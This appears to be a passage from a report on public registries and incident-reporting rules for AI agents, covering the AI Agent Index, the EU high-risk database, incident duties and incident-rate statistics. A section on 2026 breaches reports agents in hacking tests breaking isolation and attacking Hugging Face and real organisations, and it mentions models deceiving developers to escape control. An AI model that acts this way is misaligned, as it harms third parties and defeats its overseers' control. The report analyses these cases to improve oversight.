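| No information about tests by third parties | 23 |
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Known security incidents or reported concerns | 8 |

A safety document about the agent itself matters because a model can behave differently once a developer gives it tools, a memory and permission to act. Most developers published safety documents only about the underlying model, or published none.

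The four exceptions are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One case study in the paper gives the number as two, but the paper's main findings and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page both give four. Matching evidence to a product can also be hard. The AI Agent Index website lists Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise but has no entry called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so a reader would have to find out which of the three products that document covers.

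### Why disclosure is a poor guide to conduct

Staufer and colleagues read public documents and tried demonstrations, but didn't test how any agent behaves. They write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A developer that ran safety tests but kept the results private therefore gets the same "None found" as one that ran no tests. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, had an outside firm try to break into its product, but published neither the method nor the results.

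The researchers found information in all eight safety fields only for Claude Code, and in just one field for Manus. Both are among the eight agents with known incidents or concerns. Two products are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a score based on these fields would measure openness, and that people could easily mistake it for a measure of safety.

The incident entries also depend on who looked for problems and whether they published what they found. Security researchers have more reason to examine a famous browser agent than an obscure business tool, and a company that finds a flaw in its own product may never publish it. An agent without an incident in the Index may be safe or may have attracted less attention.

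If the packaging firm built its invoicing agent on one of the 13 platforms, the wholesaler could look up that platform, but not the agent itself, harbour-invoicing-01. The platform's entry might also mislead, because the researchers described the most capable agent a customer could easily set up, and the packaging firm may have switched most of those abilities off.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

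The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to run a public database of high-risk AI systems. The database covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and border control. It would probably include an agent that screens job applicants, but wouldn't normally include one that sends invoices.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, enters the information. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, as amended in July 2026, it has to supply:

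- its name and contact details;
- the system's trade name and any further reference needed to identify and trace it;
- the intended purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works;
- whether the system is on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- the countries where it is available;
- instructions for use, a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, and a certificate if an outside body issued one.

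There is no field for complaints, incidents, test results or the number of tasks completed. A reader might infer from a recall that something went seriously wrong, but the provider doesn't have to enter the reason.

Some providers decide that their system isn't high-risk even though its use is on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register. They must still do so but can give less information, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). They have to name the legal condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons. Those summaries would have helped outsiders spot companies that applied the exemption too broadly.

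Anyone will be able to read most of the database. The main exceptions are entries on systems for law enforcement, migration and border control, and on tests in real-world conditions, which only the authorities can see unless the provider agrees to publish them. The European Commission's *Article 71* calls for a machine-readable format, so a payment agent could query the database directly.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register and link to the provider's entry. Other users may register voluntarily, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A job applicant might therefore learn that a city council uses a certain hiring agent. But one provider entry normally covers every customer's copy, so the applicant couldn't look up the copy that rejected them.

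The database will be of little use before the high-risk rules apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, but the database doesn't cover those products.

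### Incident reports that the public can't read

The AI Act handles misconduct separately from registration. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident.

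Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the company using an AI system must report an incident itself if it can't reach the provider, for example because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. The authority then has seven days to act and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately.

When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the duty to report serious AI incidents was due to start in August 2026. Because the duty concerns high-risk systems, it should now have little effect before December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the amendments.

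A second duty already applies. Article 55 requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes what a report should contain, including any related pattern of near misses. A company can send what it knows and add the rest later. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

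California requires similar reports under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised summaries. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours.

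None of these duties gives a relying party a way to look up an agent. Regulators have reason to keep early reports confidential, since a report may describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet, and companies would write less candidly if competitors could read the reports. But authorities could publish a short entry once the danger has passed, listing the product, the date, the type of harm and whether the company fixed the cause. None of these systems would cover double billing, because it is far below the threshold for a serious incident.

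### Auditors, standards and approved software

California also has a 2026 law, AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors. Under the 2025 text of the bill, auditors had to enrol with a state agency, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a registry wouldn't list the invoicing agent, but the wholesaler could use it to check the audit firm that signed the agent's attestation. Enrolment wouldn't prove that the firm is competent, though.

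In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards that registries could use. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*, citing an opinion piece in another outlet, describes three parts of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The initiative doesn't include a public list of agents. If it led to a common identifier, one registry could match a complaint in another to the same agent. The designs described so far mostly can't ensure this.

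Chris Riley proposes a larger role for non-profits. He directs the Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that helps people move their personal data between services. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that users extend with add-ons called skills. He cites researchers who found that 12–20% of the skills in the collections they examined were malicious. He doubts that filters can catch every harmful add-on, so he favours listing software that people can trust.

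Riley's organisation already runs a Data Trust Registry for companies that receive people's data from other services. The registry is meant to establish who is behind a piece of software, what its privacy policy is and how it protects data. He argues that agents raise the same questions, because a user lets software collect personal data from one place and use it in another.

His comparison works well for access to data. A bank, for example, could check the registry before letting a budgeting agent read a customer's account. It works less well for conduct, because a company with an excellent privacy policy can still have an agent that pays the wrong supplier. A list of approved software also favours companies that can afford the review, as endorsements and entry fees do. A non-profit would also need funding, and if that came from large technology companies, the registry would have to show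 that it judges their agents as strictly as everyone else's.

| Record | What a reader can look up | Does it record conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | 30 products | Only publicly known incidents |
| EU database | High-risk systems, by provider and trade name | Only withdrawal or recall |
| EU and state incident reports | No individual agent | Yes, but only for authorities |
| California's auditor registry | Auditors | Not the conduct of agents |
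| NIST's initiative | Nothing, since it concerns standards | No |
| Data Trust Registry | Organisations that handle transferred data | Mainly policies and safeguards |

### Two sets of breaches in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations. These cases are a useful test because they were far more serious than an invoicing error and several organisations investigated them.

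In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic separately disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

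| | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | 16 July by Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic's tests | From April onwards | Before 30 July | 30 July |

Hugging Face knew about the attack for at least four days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own agents. During that time, a victim willing to file a complaint could not have named the agent responsible. Anthropic's earliest breach was not made public for three to four months, so a relying party that searched all public information in June would have found nothing about it.

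Records can also change after the first disclosure. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. A registry therefore needs both the date of an event and the date the maintainer learned of it. Otherwise, if a registry lists many incidents for April, a reader can't tell whether more happened that month or someone went back and checked the logs in July.

None of the public registries described so far would have recorded these breaches automatically. The agents were running in tests, so there was no reason to give them an ERC-8004 number or register a domain for them under Agent Name Service. The AI Agent Index excludes internal products and limited early releases. The EU database has no place to record incidents, and a hacking test isn't one of the uses it covers.

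The legal duties to report are a better fit, but it is still uncertain whether they apply. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office if the damage was serious enough, but the public wouldn't have seen the report. The public learned of these breaches because a victim and two developers chose to disclose them.

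Hugging Face was able to detect and investigate the attack, but a small firm may see only some odd traffic. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents they studied publish stable technical details that websites can use to recognise them, while 6 imitate an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website check where they came from. Without a signature, a firm could easily blame the wrong agent or mistake the intruder for a human visitor.

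### Which name an incident belongs to

Even when the facts are established, the maintainer has to decide where to file them. A breach during a test could belong in at least four places.

| Identifier | Who would see the warning | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone considering a product built on it | Harmless products get a bad record; an internal model may have no public name |
| Agent instance | Anyone dealing with that one running copy | The copy usually disappears when the test ends |
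| Developer | Anyone dealing with the company | Companies that test and disclose more look worse |
| Tester | Anyone hiring the team that set up the test | A badly designed test can still reveal dangerous behaviour |

Filing the record only under the model would put the same warning on an invoicing agent and a hacking agent if both used that model. That might be fair if the model tends to exceed its permissions in any setting, but not if the tester had removed safeguards that every customer's copy has. Filing it only under the instance would be precise but almost useless, because nobody will deal with those 700 copies again.

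A record filed under the developer's name is the hardest to escape, because that name lasts longest. But a registry that simply counts breaches favours companies that don't review their test runs. If one company reviews 100,000 old runs and reports three breaches, while another reviews none and reports none, the second gets the better record. The maintainer can reduce this problem by recording how each incident came to light and how many runs each company reviewed.

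The record should also name the tester, because the test itself may be at fault. If an outside firm forgets to disconnect a practice network from the internet, its next client will want to know. The agent's behaviour still matters, because an agent that stops when it notices it has reached a real company is safer than one that carries on.

A registry could give the incident its own number and link it to all four names, with the role each played, rather than choosing among them. Chan and colleagues proposed similar links between an agent and the sub-agents it creates. The record should also state whether the agent was being tested or doing a real job, and which safeguards were active. The wholesaler could then search for the model behind the invoicing agent, find the breach and see that it happened under conditions that don't apply to its payments.

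Ordinary business agents involve even more parties. HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer writes instructions and decides which actions need approval. If the packaging firm had built its invoicing agent this way, the double billing could have come from OpenAI's model, HubSpot's platform or the firm's own setup. Staufer and colleagues warn that no single company in such a chain is clearly responsible. The first registry entry may therefore have to list the cause as unknown and give a date by which the maintainer will review it.

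### Counting incidents across many agents

Regulators and insurers will want to know whether agents in general are becoming safer, which they can't tell from the number of incidents alone. If agents complete 1 million tasks with 10 incidents one year and 6 million tasks with 30 incidents the next, the number of incidents triples but the rate halves, from 10 per million tasks to 5.

An emergency service needs the number of incidents because it has to prepare to respond to 30, while a company deciding whether to trust an agent with one more task needs the rate.

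The rates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 5 to 18 incidents per million tasks for the first year and about 3 to 7 for the second. If the true rate hadn't changed, chance alone would put at least 10 of the 40 incidents in the first year about one time in 20. These calculations assume that incidents are independent, which is doubtful for agents. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, so one faulty update could cause 20 of the 30 incidents in a single week. The rate also depends on how a registry counts incidents. A registry that treats the Hugging Face attack as one incident will report a very different rate from one that counts each of the 700 agents separately.

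The rate of incidents per task also depends on how much work counts as one task. Agents might complete 1 million tasks in the first year, averaging 10 actions each, such as opening a page or sending a message, and 6 million tasks in the second year, averaging 5 actions each. If there is one incident per million actions in both years, the rate falls from 10 to 5 incidents per million tasks only because the tasks are shorter. A registry could store the number of tasks, actions and hours so that readers can choose the measure that suits their question.

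Few outsiders have any of these numbers. Developers and platforms know how many tasks their agents complete, but they may regard the figures as trade secrets, and the EU database doesn't collect them. A regulator could accept broad bands, such as 1 to 2 million tasks a month. An incident rate based on that band could be wrong by a factor of two, but that is far better than having no task count to divide by.

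Agents that have left the market need to stay in the data. Suppose 100 agents each complete 10,000 tasks in a year. Ninety of them cause one incident each and the other ten cause 11 each, for a total of 200 incidents in 1 million tasks. At the end of the year, the operators withdraw the ten worst agents, and the remaining 90 perform as before. If the withdrawn agents were removed from the data, it would show one incident per 10,000 tasks in both years, although the rate actually fell from two to one.

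| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All agents kept in the data | 200 per million tasks | 100 per million tasks |
| Withdrawn agents deleted | 100 per million tasks | 100 per million tasks |

The deletion hides the benefit of withdrawing bad agents and makes newcomers look safer than they are. Somebody who picked an agent at random in the first year faced a risk of 200 incidents per million tasks, but the edited record shows 100. The EU database has a status for systems no longer on the market, so a provider can update an entry without removing it. The registry would also need to keep the system's old task and incident counts.

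Changes in reporting rules can produce trends too. If agents cause 100 serious incidents every year and companies voluntarily report 20, a new legal duty that raises that to 80 will quadruple the recorded number. Something like this could happen in the EU after December 2027, and newspapers might well describe it as a wave of AI accidents. A maintainer can mark the date of the change, keep voluntary and compulsory reports apart, and count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year or two.

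The AI Agent Index has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the researchers kept only 9 fields unaltered, adapted 16, added 16 and dropped 8. They also changed the rules for which agents to include. These changes were reasonable because agents had changed a lot in a year, but a difference between the two editions may come from the changed fields or the new selection rules. A sound comparison would have to use only the agents in both editions and the 9 unaltered fields.
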